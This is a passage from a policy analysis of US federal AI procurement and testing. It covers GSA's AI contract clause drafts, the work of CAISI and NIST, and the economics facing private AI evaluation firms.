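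An agency buying welfare software could test it on 500 past claims that the seller hasn't seen and compare the software's decisions with the agency's. This costs little because the agency already has the claims, and a private firm would struggle to write equally realistic ones. But some of the agency's past decisions may be wrong. If 25 of the 500 were wrong, perfect software would score only 95%, while software that made the same 25 mistakes would score 100%. The agency might get more from paying outside experts to check the answers than from buying a new set of questions.

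An agency can instead let the seller do the testing. It must then watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". A seller normally can't run a test without seeing the questions, so this option gives up the secrecy the memo otherwise calls for. The memo also provides no money to reproduce the results.

The companion memo puts some pressure on agencies to take tests seriously. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, which includes software whose output is the main basis for a decision about someone's access to government services. Agencies must stop or pause high-impact AI that does not comply, according to the National Law Review. They can waive the practices but must justify each waiver and report it publicly.

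The purchasing memo tells agencies to address vendor lock-in while sellers are still competing, which is how the Army obtained better data rights to its Stryker gun system. Contracts must include protections such as help with moving to a new supplier, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear prices. The memo also suggests giving credit to bidders that document their testing scripts and methods.

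An agency with its own test cases is less dependent on its supplier, because it can run the same cases on a rival product. But it should not keep them in a tool owned by an AI developer. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals dashboard, which customers used for testing, on 30 November 2026. Anthropic was due to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day. A customer that used both would have had to rebuild its tests just when it needed them to judge a replacement model.

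### Testing tools from CAISI

GSA, the government's central buyer, agreed in March 2026 to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at NIST. The centre was originally called the AI Safety Institute, and by late October 2026 it had changed its name again, to CAISSI.

CAISI supplies testing tools and advice for USAi, GSA's AI platform for federal staff. GSA says CAISI helps it choose benchmarks, interpret scores and try out models in real federal work. The two will also write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use.

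GSA expects this to save agencies from duplicating one another's work. If 24 agencies each paid an evaluator $50,000 to run the same test on the same chatbot, they would spend $1.2 million. GSA could instead pay for the test once and share the result. Private evaluators would lose up to $1.15 million in sales, but this kind of displacement is hard to object to because the government would lose very little information.

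A shared test is less useful once an agency has connected a chatbot to its own files and given it special instructions. Someone then has to test the agency's version, a service that an outside firm could sell. Checklists could discourage agencies from buying it, because an official who only has to confirm that someone ran a benchmark may not ask whether the benchmark resembles the agency's work.

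Private firms could also benefit from CAISI's work if they can see it. A firm that knows which methods GSA trusts can build tests that use them, and free public tools would lower its costs, as Inspect does in Britain. But the purchasing memo also told GSA to create an online collection of AI purchasing tools and resources that only executive branch agencies can use. If CAISI's tools were available only there, they would compete with private products without helping firms improve them.

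### Three versions of GSA's contract clause

GSA published the first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Under the draft, the government could test a seller's system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the seller had to provide tools for running these tests automatically on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". This right was valuable because it covered the whole product and not only the model.

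Sellers also had to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, which AI systems they used. On request, they had to hand over existing documents on performance, known biases and their methods of testing for political bias.

The draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data, which sellers were not allowed to train their models on. The EU AI Office needs similar protection for its private tests. A contractual ban helps, though an agency would struggle to prove that a seller had broken it.

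The same wording could worry private evaluators. The government was to own all government data, which included any benchmark it "used". Read literally, that covered a test an agency had only licensed from a private firm. A contract between the government and an AI seller should not be able to transfer a third party's property, but an evaluator would be wise to settle ownership in its own contract.

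After industry objections, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June and received more than 75 comments on it. It issued the final text in a memo that it updated on 28 September (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 1 October 2026). Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. The table shows how some of the main terms changed.

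| Term | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Standard for the model's answers | "Commercial efforts" to make them truthful and neutral | They "must" be truthful and neutral | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
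| Government's right to suspend use | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing the system after a termination for cause | No cap | A cap that the contracting officer fills in | 25% of the affected order |

The government kept its right to run automated tests, including for bias, truthfulness and safety. But according to Zava, sellers now only have to make "best efforts" to provide the tools for these tests. The clause also doesn't require agencies to run them.

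Sellers who identify a change that makes a model less truthful or weakens its safeguards must report it within seven days. Before replacing a model, they must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new versions, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company decides when the model is retired, the seller has five business days to pass on that company's notice and must try to provide the new model as soon as it is available.

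Fifteen days is not enough time to find an evaluator and run a test. Under the Pentagon's 2022 testing agreement, checking a request and waiting for bids would alone take about that long. An agency therefore needs its own testers or an evaluator already under contract.

### What contractors and critics said

Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the underlying model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these companies cannot describe a developer's internal tests because developers do not share them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir similarly objected to being held responsible for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. PSC (2026),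 another contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence for the government but wanted lighter duties and more time to comply.

Sellers don't need an outside test to show that they comply with the final clause. They can use terms in their subcontracts, statements from subcontractors and records of their own checks, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The resellers' problem could otherwise have created work for evaluators. An outside firm can test a finished product's answers without seeing the developer's records, and it could sell much of the same evidence to every company that resells the model. If 30 resellers each paid $20,000, the firm would earn $600,000.

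The coalition also said that nobody could test whether a model was "neutral, nonpartisan", and asked for objective criteria or an established evaluation framework. Clear criteria would have given evaluators a definite standard to test against. GSA instead removed most of the disputed language, which came from a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

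The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that the final clause left less room for political misuse but that officials might still use it to pressure a vendor.

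Officials could make a test unfair in a different way from AI companies. They could write a secret benchmark that penalises answers they dislike, and the seller could not object to questions it had not seen. An evaluator that those officials choose and pay would only partly guard against this. It would help more if agencies published the scoring rules, kept the questions secret and let outside experts review a sample of them.

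### NIST's tests on hidden data

In July 2026 NIST announced its AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary.

The first three tasks all involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to accept very few other tests and models in the first of four phases, while it works out how to develop tests with outside partners. It plans to accept a small number in the second phase. So far, NIST offers little competition to a firm that tests chatbots or welfare software.

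NIST could compete more with private evaluation firms as it adds tasks. A developer that can cite a NIST result has less reason to pay for a private evaluation, particularly if NIST charges little or nothing. A private firm would find it hard to match both NIST's reputation and its price.

NIST also wants organisations with data to take part, which may let private firms join. A firm with a good collection of medical images, for example, could contribute a test and use NIST's results to show customers that the test distinguishes strong models from weak ones. It is unclear whether NIST would pay for such data or what rights the firm would keep. Without payment or the right to sell related tests, the firm would mostly be giving its product away.

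### When agencies would pay an outside evaluator

CAISI has also bought tests from private organizations. It awarded SecureBio, a non-profit, a contract for biological evaluations before SecureBio won similar work from the EU AI Office in early 2026. SecureBio does not give the price or date of the CAISI contract, so it is hard to judge how many staff the contract could support. But the government paid for this work, whereas Scale AI had to cover its own share of the cost of the research agreement that produced DualChem.

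It makes sense for a public institute to buy biology test questions from outside, because it may not employ enough specialists to write good ones. The institute can still run the tests and keep dangerous results secret. This gives private suppliers work without making them depend on the companies whose models the government tests.

If agencies do all the evaluation work themselves, the margin an evaluation firm expects on government orders (G) falls to zero. Free public tools may also reduce the firm's margin from other customers (P). If agencies accept sellers' own evidence, P rises only when sellers choose to hire outside evaluators. FedRAMP requires cloud companies to hire an assessor, but the AI purchasing memo lets sellers use their own staff.

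Regular testing of new versions could support a private firm. In the welfare example, the firm needs $6 million over three years and expects $1.5 million of that from private customers, which leaves $4.5 million, or $1.5 million a year. Suppose an agency's AI supplier releases six versions a year and the firm earns a margin of $25,000 for testing each one. Each agency brings in $150,000 a year, so the firm needs ten agencies. It might not find ten federal agencies that decide welfare claims, but it could more easily find ten that use the same office assistant.

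Agencies could also pay outsiders to repeat some of sellers' tests. If agencies accepted 300 such tests a year and had a random fifth of them repeated at $30,000 each, the repeats would cost $1.8 million a year. In Gujarat, repeat measurements were part of a reform that made auditors far more honest. The purchasing memo already calls for reproducible results, so agencies would mainly need the money and a way to assign the evaluators.

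### Federal plans that could change demand

White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, for security risks. They did not plan to review open models, though this could change as the technology advances, according to a *New York Times* report that Will cites. It is unclear whether outside evaluators will take part in the reviews. Agencies that use open models will have to rely on other tests. This leaves more room for private firms, especially since they can download and test these models without the developer's permission.

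The Commerce Department has suggested another public tester, its National AI Center, which opened in San Francisco in March to help American AI companies sell abroad. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July the department's chief technology officer, Moksh Jawa, said the centre could also serve as an "evaluative front end" for federal buyers, preferably with GSA. The centre could help small companies reach agencies that have never heard of them. But someone else should do the testing, because the centre promotes these companies' exports and so has a reason to speak well of their products.

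GSA's clause still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, and GSA has not set the dates. GSA could use this process to require agencies to test high-impact systems before use and after major updates, and to specify when agencies must hire an outside evaluator. The testing would need its own budget, or agencies would have the same reasons to avoid ordering it as the Pentagon's programme offices had.
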